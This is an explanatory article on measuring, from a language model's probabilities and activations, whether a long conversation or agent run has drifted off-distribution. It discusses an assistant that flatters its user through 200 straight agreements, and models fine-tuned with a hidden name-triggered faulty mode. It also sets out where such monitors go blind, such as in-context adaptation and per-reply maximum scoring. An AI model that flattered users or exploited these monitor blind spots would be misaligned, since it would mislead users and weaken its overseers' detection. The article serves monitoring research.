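# Measuring from model internals whether a long trajectory has drifted off-distribution

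## How can a long conversation be unfamiliar to a model when every passage in it looks ordinary?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chat assistants and AI agents are language models running in a loop. The model writes a message or a command, a person or a program responds, and the model continues from the text with that response added. Over hundreds of rounds, the accumulated text can become unlike anything the developers trained or tested the model on. Researchers call this distribution shift, or drift when it happens gradually. They can look for it by reading the transcript or by measuring the numbers the model computes while processing it. Reading is enough when some passage is plainly odd. Measurements from inside the model look most attractive when each passage would pass as normal and only the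 whole is strange, because reading is then less effective.

### What the model computes

Models process text as tokens, which range from single characters to whole words. A model's context is the tokens available to it when it predicts the next one, and its context window is the most it can take. To get past this limit, the software around an agent often replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary (context compaction). A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one conversation or agent run, including any that no longer fit in the context window. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty agent runs, defines an agent's trajectory as an instruction followed by a series of triples of a thought, an action and the observation the environment returns. In a plain conversation, the user's messages take the place of the observations.

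Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant from example conversations and rewards. The two sets of data are very different, so text that is common in one can be rare or absent in the other.

A model is a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and every layer takes that vector as input and adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and its values at particular tokens and layers are the model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) took activations from one layer near the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one vector per token, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens yields 100,000 vectors. Most current models are transformers, whose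 layers use attention to bring information from earlier tokens into a later token's vector. The vector at the newest token can therefore carry traces of anything in the context, including a pattern spread over two hundred turns, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

### The local-window argument

There is a reasonable argument that the problem hardly exists. If a model mostly needs the last few hundred tokens to predict the next one, and those tokens look like training text, then every prediction is a familiar task, however long the trajectory is.

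Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) write in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that a model using only a sliding window as long as its training context would do reasonably well on long sequences, because each prediction would be equivalent to processing a sequence of familiar length. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* reaches a similar view in response to a claim that goes back to the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, that small errors accumulate until a model's output no longer resembles human text. The post argues that if the patterns of human thought fit into some finite length of text, then once the context window exceeds that length, we should look at the quality of the next step.

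The best theoretical support comes from Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. Let I be the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence, meaning how much knowing everything so far reduces uncertainty about everything to come. They prove that the best predictor restricted to the last ℓ observations falls short of an ideal predictor with the whole past by at most I/ℓ on average, no matter how far back the dependencies reach. The shortfall is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the gap between two probability distributions. If I were 100 bits, a window of 1,000 tokens would leave an average shortfall of at most 0.1 bits per token. Intuitively, whenever the restricted predictor does badly, the surprising observation reveals something about the past, and the total information available to reveal is at most I.

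Language models often need only the most recent text to predict the next token. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took documents of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and picked positions where a model predicted the true next token by a clear margin over the runner-up. They then hid all but the last 32 tokens before each position and lengthened the visible text until the model got the token right again. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough.

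In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) prove for an idealised attention mechanism that what a model learns on short sequences carries over to longer ones if each token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. Their basic proof also assumes that those earlier tokens are close together, which they concede is typically false in practice, but a technique that relabels positions removes this requirement. The proof further assumes that all the irrelevant tokens come from one fixed background distribution. This assumption matters more for drift, because the background changes when a trajectory drifts.

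The 96-token figure also makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because Vakilian and colleagues kept only the predictions that the model got right with confidence, which favours easy tokens. In a second test, the short context had to reproduce the model's whole distribution over next tokens, and the advantage of short contexts shrank. Under their stricter threshold, a sizeable group of tokens needed nearly the full input, mainly in the shorter documents. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that, in almost all settings, doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict. This is compatible with the short-context results, because a token can be predictable from its own sentence and still become slightly more predictable when the model also sees the previous chapter.

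A bigger difficulty is that these results concern averages, usually perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, reached perplexities comparable to those of models with far longer windows, and perplexity was a poor guide to how well models handled most long-text tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity does track performance when researchers compute it only over context-sensitive tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of other people's measurements, puts the share of tokens that depend on distant context at 5–10%. The local-window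 argument can therefore hold for most tokens but fail for the few that determine where a conversation goes.

Sharan and colleagues read their own theorem as partly a negative result about average error as a yardstick, because the main message of a narrative is not contained in any single short segment. Their example is *Sunspring*, a short film with a machine-generated script in which the individual lines mostly make sense but the plot does not. The theorem also averages over sequences drawn from the distribution itself, so a trajectory that the distribution almost never produces barely affects the average, and the bound guarantees nothing about it.

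Ordinary text can also put a model into an unfamiliar internal state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found this in recurrent models, which compress everything they have processed into a state of fixed size, whereas transformers can look back at the tokens themselves. They ran recurrent models on ordinary text well past their training length. In one small model, Mamba-2 130m, which was trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Several models predicted text less well beyond their training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute this to long inputs producing states that the models never reached in training. To test this, they trained the models a little further, starting each text from the state left over from a different one. After about 500 steps of this, models trained on 2,000-token contexts worked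 at up to 128,000 tokens, which is good evidence that the problem lay in the states rather than the text. Transformers keep no state of this kind, so the finding shows only that a similar problem is possible in them.

### Two hundred agreements

Checking a conversation a few replies at a time can miss a pattern that is unusual only over the whole length. Suppose that in the reference data an assistant agrees with the user in 90% of its replies, each reply independent of the rest. Five agreements in a row then have probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so anyone reading five replies at a time sees the most common pattern. Two hundred in a row have probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. A conversation of that length would typically contain 20 disagreements, give or take about four, rather than none.

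A longer window helps only slowly, since it must cover 29 replies before an unbroken run of agreement has a probability under 5%. Better next-step prediction does not help, because the replies are independent in the reference data. Earlier replies carry no information about the next one, so the ideal forecast is always a 0.9 probability of agreement. Unbroken agreement is unusual in its total number of agreements, but it is also the single most probable sequence of 200 replies, which is a problem for any detector that simply looks for low probability.

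Local novelty is visible within a short window of text, while global novelty is visible only across the whole trajectory, as in the run of agreements.

Razied, a commenter whose argument *Contra LeCun* sets out to answer, gives a more general derivation. Let p be the process that generates internet text and q the model. Over n tokens, a typical internet text has probability of about exp(−n·H(p)) under p, where H is the entropy, the average unpredictability per token. Text written by the model typically has probability exp(−n·(D + H(q))) under p, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. Any difference between the two exponents grows with n, even though it can't be seen at any single step. Razied also argues that the model's text is always less probable, but this doesn't follow. The argument treats p as a perfect language model with unlimited context and concludes that H(q) must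 be larger than H(p), because conditioning on more information never raises entropy. That rule holds within a single distribution, and p and q are different distributions. A model that is more repetitive than its reference, such as the endlessly agreeable assistant, can have a very low H(q).

The figure of 7 in 10 billion assumes that each agreement is independent of the others. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists independence among the assumptions behind exponential arguments about model errors, and notes that the curve can loosen dramatically without it. Suppose that in one reference conversation in a hundred, the user is almost always right, so the assistant agrees with probability 0.999 at each turn. Then 200 straight agreements occur in about 8 conversations per 1,000, more than ten million times the original estimate, while the average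 rate of agreement hardly changes. Telling whether the trajectory is unusual therefore requires data on how turns within whole conversations depend on one another, as well as the average rate.

Detectors for agent runs have to handle both kinds of novelty. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged vectors for an agent's individual steps and looked for outliers among the averages. The vectors came from a separate text encoder, not from the agent's own activations. This method scored below 0.70 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, because averaging diluted the few anomalous steps. A second method compared the whole run with its assigned task and scored about 0.82. It can catch a run whose steps are all reasonable but belong to a different task, though it still ignores the order of the steps.

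### Unusual compared with what?

Off-distribution means improbable or atypical under a stated reference distribution, the set of texts or activations used for comparison. Nearly every agent run is atypical compared with pretraining text, since few web pages consist of four hundred terminal commands interspersed with a model's comments. Post-training conversations make the format routine, but perhaps not the length. Both are routine in last month's traffic at a company that sells a coding agent, where a Victorian sermon would be unusual despite being ordinary in pretraining data. The same trajectory can therefore be off-distribution under one reference and not under another, and both results can be correct. Outside researchers often have to use a substitute reference set because developers rarely publish their post-training data or user traffic.

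If the reference set holds only short conversations, a detector may mark every long trajectory as unfamiliar just because it is long. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, describe the accumulating context of a conversation as a distribution shift in its own right. Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Their probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, learned from short prompts and did not generalize to long ones.

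An unusual conversation can be harmless. An assistant that agrees with its user two hundred times may be flattering the user, or the user may have been right each time. Harmful text can also be typical of its kind, as a standard phishing email is. Unusual internal states don't necessarily make a model less capable. The recurrent models that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired predicted better than the unrepaired ones, even though their state vectors were larger, by the usual measure, at almost all positions. Some abilities may also hold up better than others as a conversation gets longer. One participant in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* expects grammar to survive at any length, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, from which a model can learn to recover. The same discussion describes GPT-4, a model from 2023, playing legal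 chess for about 30 moves and then losing track of the board.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Researchers can look for drift from inside the model in three ways. Probability methods use the probabilities the model assigns to a trajectory's tokens to test whether the text is harder, or suspiciously easier, to predict than the reference text. Distance methods measure how far the trajectory's activations lie from a reference set. Direction methods measure how far the activations extend along a direction that represents a character trait, such as flattery or the model's default assistant manner. Researchers have used direction methods to follow a model's persona through a conversation.

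Each method produces a score, and a detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on a threshold, but it does not give the false positive rate, which operators also need. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that the detector flags at the threshold in use.

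False positives add up over a long trajectory, much as the agreements do. If a detector runs after every turn and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary turns, it will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of ordinary 200-turn conversations, assuming its errors are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring turns share most of their context and so their errors cluster. Even so, a false positive rate measured on single prompts should not be used as the rate per trajectory.

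## Can the model's own probabilities show that a trajectory has become unusual?

A language model computes a probability for every token it reads or writes, so these probabilities are the easiest internal signal to collect. They require no extra training or access to activations, and anyone with the model can recompute them from a saved transcript. The simplest detector, which raises an alarm whenever a trajectory's probability is low, works badly in general and fails completely on the assistant that agrees with its user two hundred times.

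### From one token to a whole trajectory

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule does not assume independence, and a language model computes each factor on the right. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, the total surprisal of the sequence. Perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal, is therefore P(x₁, …, xₙ) to the power −1/n. A model with a perplexity of 20 on some text is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Logarithms to base 2 give surprisal in bits.

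Total probability is a poor test of novelty because it shrinks with length. At 3 bits per token, an ordinary text of 1,000 tokens has probability 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and one of 2,000 tokens has probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Perplexity corrects for length, but it mainly reflects how predictable a text is, which varies a lot among ordinary texts. A software licence is easier to predict than a poem, even for a model trained on plenty of both. Averaging also hides rare events. One token with a surprisal of 10 bits adds only 0.001 bits to the average surprisal per token of a 10,000-token trajectory.

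Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that this last weakness exists in transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones, always output the more probable symbol and use a common positional encoding. If such a model copies one string confidently and correctly however long it gets, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the two log-perplexities converged, with some noise because the model sometimes tried to end its turn early. The paper is about choosing between models and doesn't test novelty detection, but a long, monotonous agent log with one decisive entry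 has much the same structure as these strings.

### How raw probability has performed

The best-known failure came from image models. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the kind it was trained on (recounted in Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*). A detector that treated low probability as a sign that an image was unlike the training data would have flagged the wrong pictures.

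For text, the same detector can do very well or worse than chance, depending on the kind of novelty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on one dataset and used its perplexity to spot texts from others. With short film reviews as the reference, the AUROC was 0.98 against longer film reviews and 0.99 against reviews of businesses. Another test used sentence pairs from a logical inference dataset as the reference and compared them with deliberately odd pairs. The AUROC was 0.20 when the first sentence ended with "and true is true" repeated five times, and 0.045 when the second sentence largely repeated the first but contradicted it with an antonym. Repetition had made the odd texts easier to predict than the ordinary ones. The odd pairs resemble the endlessly agreeable assistant in this respect, though they are only a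 few sentences long.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured the perplexity of summarisation and translation models on their own output, as would happen if an agent's own probabilities served as its monitor. The summarisation model was trained on BBC articles. Its perplexity distinguished Reddit stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.91, but the AUROC was only 0.42 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where perplexity tended to be lower than on BBC articles. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", and a model can easily assign high probability to a stock sentence like that whatever the article is about. For a translation model, the AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine test sets.

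With newsgroup posts as the reference and short film reviews as the unfamiliar texts, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.008 for raw likelihood under Llama 2 and Mistral models. Their score was total probability, and the reviews were much shorter than the posts, so almost every review looked more familiar than almost every post. They also attribute the result to length. It is good evidence against ranking texts of different lengths by total probability, but weak evidence about perplexity, for which the results from 2021 and 2022 are more relevant.

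### Text that is too predictable

A better test would also treat mean surprisal as suspicious when it is unusually low compared with the distribution's entropy. A long sequence of symbols drawn independently from a distribution will almost certainly have a mean surprisal close to that entropy. In information theory, this is called the asymptotic equipartition property, and the sequences whose mean surprisal is close to the entropy form the typical set.

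Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, extend the result to language models, whose tokens depend heavily on one another. At each position, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution is the expected surprisal of the next token. They prove that, for long texts sampled from the model, the mean surprisal converges to the mean of these entropies. The proof works despite the dependence between tokens because the gap between actual and expected surprisal at each position has a mean of zero, given the preceding tokens. The gaps at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their average over n tokens shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. A text can fall outside the typical set because it is too surprising (under-typical) or too predictable (over-typical).

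The simplest example is a model with two tokens that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9. Its expected surprisal is 0.47 bits per token. The most probable string of a given length repeats one token and averages 0.15 bits per token, while the least probable alternates between the two tokens and averages 3.3 bits, so neither is typical.

The agreeable assistant produces the same numbers, with replies in place of tokens. Under the reference distribution, an agreement has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, and a disagreement has 3.32 bits. Two hundred agreements total 30.4 bits, while an ordinary conversation, with about 180 agreements and 20 disagreements, totals 93.8 bits. The standard deviation is √(0.9 · 0.1) · log₂ 9, or 0.95 bits, per reply, and √200 times that, or 13.4 bits, for the conversation. Perplexity per reply is 1.11, compared with about 1.38 normally, so a detector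 that looks for high perplexity would rank this conversation among the most normal it had scored. A two-sided test would flag it, because z = (30.4 − 93.8) / 13.4 = −4.7.

The exact probability of values that low is 7 in 10 billion, as calculated earlier. A bell curve gives about one in a million because it is a poor approximation so far from the mean. Mudireddy and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't assume a bell curve, under which the probability of a deviation of at least α standard deviations is at most 1/α². Here the bound is 4.5%, which is far too loose to set a useful false alarm rate.

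They checked the convergence on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with generated texts of up to 10,240 tokens. In the runs they show, mean surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of its expected value. An article from *Harper's Magazine* was clearly under-typical for the Llama model, while an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was over-typical, evidently because the model had memorised it. All of these were single continuous texts, so using the test on a conversation with several participants is an extrapolation.

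### What happens when the model adapts

Some of the longest generated texts were repetitive and ungrammatical but still typical by this test, which compares a text's actual surprisal with the surprisal expected under the model's own predictions. Those predictions depend on the preceding text, so they drift with it. As a text becomes repetitive, the model assigns more probability to further repetition, so actual and expected surprisal fall together and the gap between them stays small.

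If the model has adapted to the agreements and gives each one a probability of 0.999, two hundred of them have a total surprisal of 0.29 bits, compared with an expected 2.28 bits and a standard deviation of 4.45. That gives z = −0.45, so the same conversation no longer triggers the alarm. This assumes that the model adapts before the first reply. If it instead gives the first 20 agreements a probability of 0.9 before switching to 0.999, z is about −1.4, which is still unremarkable. Worse, once the model has adapted, the first disagreement would have a surprisal of 10 bits, three times its surprisal under the reference, so the assistant would look anomalous when it started behaving normally again.

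The theorem makes this outcome almost unavoidable for text that the model wrote itself. Long samples from a model are nearly always typical for that model, whatever their content, so an agent's own messages will nearly always pass the test. The theorem doesn't cover user messages and tool results, which come from elsewhere, but the model adapts to them too.

When a model scores its own continuation, the expected surprisal therefore has to come from outside the trajectory. Freezing the model's weights isn't enough, because the adaptation happens in the context. A developer can score a set of reference conversations in the same way, store the mean and spread of their total surprisal, and compare each new conversation with those. If the model's probabilities stay near 0.9 in the reference conversations, the adapted total of 0.29 bits lies 7 standard deviations below the stored mean, so adaptation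 now strengthens the signal.

| How the 200 agreements are scored | Total surprisal (bits) | Expected (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement probability fixed at 0.9 | 30.4 | 93.8 | 13.4 | −4.7 |
| Model adapts to 0.999 and supplies its own expectation | 0.29 | 2.28 | 4.45 | −0.45 |
| Model adapts to 0.999, expectation stored from reference conversations | 0.29 | 93.8 | 13.4 | −7.0 |

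The stored conversations must be about as long as the new one, because surprisal also falls as the context grows in ordinary text. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, the perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Even if the stored conversations are well matched, any threshold that flags the 200 agreements will also flag most conversations with the users from the earlier example who are almost always right.

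### Comparing two models

A second model can also supply a fixed point of comparison. If a text came from one of two known distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that choosing between them by the ratio of the text's probabilities under each gives the fewest misses for any given rate of false alarms. In novelty detection, nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar texts, so Zhang and colleagues use a general pretrained model as a stand-in. They argue that using raw probability alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar texts are random strings of characters, which they almost never are.

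The developer fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained model on the reference texts, computes the log-probability of a new text under both models, and subtracts the fine-tuned model's value from the original's. The difference is low when the text resembles the reference texts, because fine-tuning has made it more probable, and high when it doesn't. The text's length and general predictability affect both values in much the same way, so the subtraction largely removes their effect.

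On the newsgroup posts and film reviews, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to at least 0.995. The gain was smaller on harder material, such as requests outside a digital assistant's range of topics, where the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.92 with the smaller Llama 2 model. On spam text messages, the ratio did worse than raw probability, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.96. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose, which breaks the assumption that unfamiliar texts are ordinary language. An agent run full of corrupted tool output might break it too.

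More recent evidence for the ratio comes from detectors of machine-written text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested whether such detectors mistake formal human writing for a machine's more often than informal human writing. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean no preference. Plain surprisal scored 0.68, because formal prose is highly predictable, while two detectors that normalise by the probabilities of comparable text scored 0.33 and 0.45. Smirnov argues that plain surprisal stands in for the numerator of a likelihood ratio but omits the denominator. Restoring the denominator step by step removed the excess of flagged formal writing. Detecting drift is a different task, but the same error makes repetitive text look safe there.

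The ratio depends heavily on the choice of second model. If the alternative to the reference is an assistant that agrees 99.9% of the time, the 200 agreements favour it by 30.1 bits, odds of more than a billion to one. If the alternative agrees half the time, they favour the reference by 170 bits, and the trajectory looks extremely normal. A ratio can only show which of two models fits better, so the developer has to guess roughly what drift will look like. Adaptation also limits the ratio, because once both models have seen enough agreements to predict the next one with near certainty, further agreements add nothing to the evidence from before they adapted.

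The ratio's accuracy also depends on which tokens are scored. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday reasoning questions to a chat model specialised in law and tried to detect from its answers that the questions were outside its field. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.99 when computed on the answer alone, but 0.0045 when computed on the answer given the question. With a mathematics model and a set of yes-or-no questions, the conditional version did better, at 0.75 against 0.61. Every message in a trajectory has a context, so a monitor would have to choose at each turn whether to condition on it, and these results give no general rule for choosing. The tests covered posts, reviews, emails and single questions, so the ratio's accuracy over hundreds of turns is still unknown. Computed at each turn, the ratio measures divergence from a reference model, which can be tracked through an agent run.

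### Comparing the full context with a recent window

The second model can be the same model with most of the trajectory hidden. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, define the long-short difference of a token xᵢ as

log P(xᵢ | full context) − log P(xᵢ | last K tokens)

where K is small, for example 64. With natural logarithms, a difference of 2 means that the full context makes the token about seven times as probable. They tested this on a task in which the model has to retrieve a value from somewhere in a long prompt. Most tokens of the value had a difference above 2, and most of the words around it had one below 0.5. The difference alone identified the value's tokens with 85.6% accuracy. Some tokens gain from the full context but remain improbable even with it, and excluding these raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

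Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only over the key tokens that pass both tests. Across a range of models, LongPPL correlated at −0.96 with scores on a long-context benchmark, while ordinary perplexity showed almost no correlation. Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL should also be less affected by the averaging problem they identify, because it averages over far fewer tokens.

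Key tokens are rare, and they become rarer as the window grows. Fang and colleagues found a difference above 2 for fewer than 10% of tokens in government reports. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used reports of about 32,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, and also required key tokens to be easy to predict from the full context. Only 1.42% of tokens qualified. Another 25% were easy to predict from the full context but slightly easier without the distant text.

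This scarcity limits how often a monitor could measure LongPPL. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL is often unstable, with occasional huge spikes, for texts with fewer than 10 key tokens. If 1.42% of tokens are key tokens, a text needs about 700 tokens to contain ten, and many conversation turns are shorter than that.

Vakilian and colleagues compare the model's next-token distribution given only the last 32 tokens with its distribution given the full context. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, and report that a simple threshold on it reliably separates predictions that need distant context from those that don't. The distance doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so a monitor could compute it while the agent is still writing.

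Researchers built these measures to study how models use long documents, and they would need some changes to detect drift. Suppose the model gives each agreement a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the last reply and 0.999 when it sees the whole conversation. The difference is 0.10 in natural logarithms, so LongPPL's threshold would discard all 200 replies. But the differences add up to 30.1 bits, exactly the likelihood ratio calculated above, because their sum is a likelihood ratio between two versions of one model. A drift detector should therefore sum the small differences instead of counting the large ones.

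The sum would still need a reference set, because an ordinary agent run also refers back to file names and decisions from its first few minutes, and the full context makes those easier to predict. The window also has to be short enough that the model can't pick up the pattern from it. A window of 4,096 tokens could hold dozens of brief, agreeable replies, enough for the model to adapt to them, and the difference between the two contexts would then be close to zero.

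## Can distance between activations separate familiar contexts from unfamiliar ones?

Once a model has adapted to two hundred agreements, it gives the next one a high probability, so that probability alone can't be used to detect that the context is unusual. The activations might still be useful, because they can encode the format, language and tone of a whole conversation even when none of these affects the next token. In tests on single prompts and short conversations, distance methods ranged from near-perfect detection to no better than chance, depending mostly on the kind of unfamiliarity.

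### From activations to a score

The developer first picks a layer, since a text can look ordinary at one layer and odd at another. The developer then chooses how to reduce the trajectory's vectors, one per token, to something comparable. They can take the vector at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, average the vectors over a message or the whole trajectory (pooling), or score every token and keep the highest score.

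The developer then runs the model on the reference set, reduces each text in the same way, and computes the mean μ of the resulting vectors and their covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For a new vector x, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, calculating the Mahalanobis distance means dividing each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, if a reference set is centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 10 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, the point (15, 0) has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5, which is ordinary. The point (0, 3) is much nearer the centre in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3/0.5 = 6, because the reference vectors rarely lie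 that far from the centre along the second coordinate.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) is at a distance of 2.1 from the mean and the point (2, −2) is at a distance of 8.9. A detector that ignored the correlation would assign both points a distance of 2.8.

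*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with straight-line distance on 10,000 harmless and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC was 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for straight-line distance. The vectors came from a separate text encoder, so the result is evidence for the Mahalanobis formula but doesn't show that it works on the activations of a monitored model.

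To set a threshold, the developer scores reference texts that were not used for fitting and picks a high percentile of those scores, such as the 99th. Using the fitting texts would make the threshold too low, because μ and Σ were fitted to them. Even careful calibration can miss its target. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) used 200 clean prompts, leaving each one out in turn when fitting the last stage of their detector, and aimed for a false positive rate of 10%. The rate in their main tests was 12.5–15.7%, which they attributed to the small sample.

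An unusually low distance can also be a sign of trouble. For a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, the average squared distance from the centre is 1,024, so a typical vector has a distance of about 32, and 90% of vectors fall between 30.8 and 33.2. Ganguly and colleagues found that their vectors for 10,000 harmless texts also formed a hollow shell around the centre. A vector at the exact centre has a distance of 0, so a test that flags only high distances would treat it as familiar, although the reference set contains nothing like it. A two-sided threshold helps here, as it does with text that is too predictable.

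### What pooling does to the two hundred agreements

Whether a detector can identify global novelty depends largely on the choice of pooling. Suppose one direction in activation space has a value of 1 when the assistant agrees and −1 when it disagrees. If the reference assistant agrees in 90% of its replies, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. An agreement is then 0.33 standard deviations from the mean, and a disagreement is 3 standard deviations from it.

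A detector that scores each reply and keeps the maximum would give 0.33 to the two hundred agreements and 3 to almost every ordinary conversation of that length, so the unusual conversation would get the lower score. Averaging before scoring works much better. In reference conversations, the average over 200 replies has a standard deviation of 0.6/√200, or 0.042, so an average of exactly 1 lies 4.7 standard deviations from the mean. The surprisal test with fixed probabilities gave the same figure.

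This only works if the reference set also consists of averages over about 200 replies. When compared with single replies, the averaged vector still scores 0.33. In 1,024 dimensions, a single reference vector is typically at a distance of 32 from the centre, and the average of 100 independent ones is at 3.2, so a detector fitted on single vectors would put long averages near the centre whatever they contained.

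The distance of 4.7 also assumes that replies are independent. If neighbouring replies have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with separation, the 200 replies carry about as much information as ten or eleven independent ones, and the distance falls to 1.1. The same applies to tokens, because their vectors overlap heavily with those of their neighbours.

The last token's vector avoids the averaging, but it helps only if the model carries forward something like a count of agreements. A model that already assigns a probability of 0.999 to the next agreement may not need that count.

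### Other measures of unfamiliarity

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance to a broad background set from the squared distance to the reference set. A text in a rare language lies far from both sets, so the subtraction removes much of the distance due to the language alone. If both sets are Gaussian, the result is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, up to a constant and a factor of two, similar to the likelihood ratio between two language models.

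*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes an early use of outlier scores. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used a simplified relative distance to make an assistant turn down harmful or unusual requests, and found anomalies easier to detect in larger models. In preliminary experiments, Johnston and colleagues got worse results from this score than from plain Mahalanobis distance, and dropped it.

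Both distances describe the reference set as a single cloud, which fits poorly if the set contains, for example, both program code and casual chat. Suppose the two kinds form clusters at −10 and 10 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. A point at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although no reference text is near it. The local outlier factor compares the density of reference points around the new point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal. The point at 0 would get a much higher value, because it is far from any reference point while its nearest neighbours are in dense clusters.

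Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a new text but never on the reference texts. This count is easy to interpret, but it would need adjusting for length. Suppose a feature is active at random on one token in 100,000. The probability that it is never active in a reference set of 20,000 tokens is 0.82, and the probability that it is active at least once in an ordinary trajectory of 100,000 tokens is 0.63. About half of such features would therefore count as new in an ordinary trajectory.

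These choices mattered less than one might expect, since where one measure failed, the others usually failed too. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of unseen features.

### Models with a hidden second mode

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers try to detect when a model reaches its output in an unusual way, without knowing beforehand what that way will look like. Johnston and colleagues trace the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. To test it, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and by a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like").

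The detectors' reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test was to separate hard Alice-like questions from hard Bob-like ones, all with new names. This is a good design because difficulty alone doesn't separate the two groups, which are both harder than the reference set. *MAD research update*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that in the original version of the task, with only two names, a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" appeared in the prompt. Adding names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset but one.

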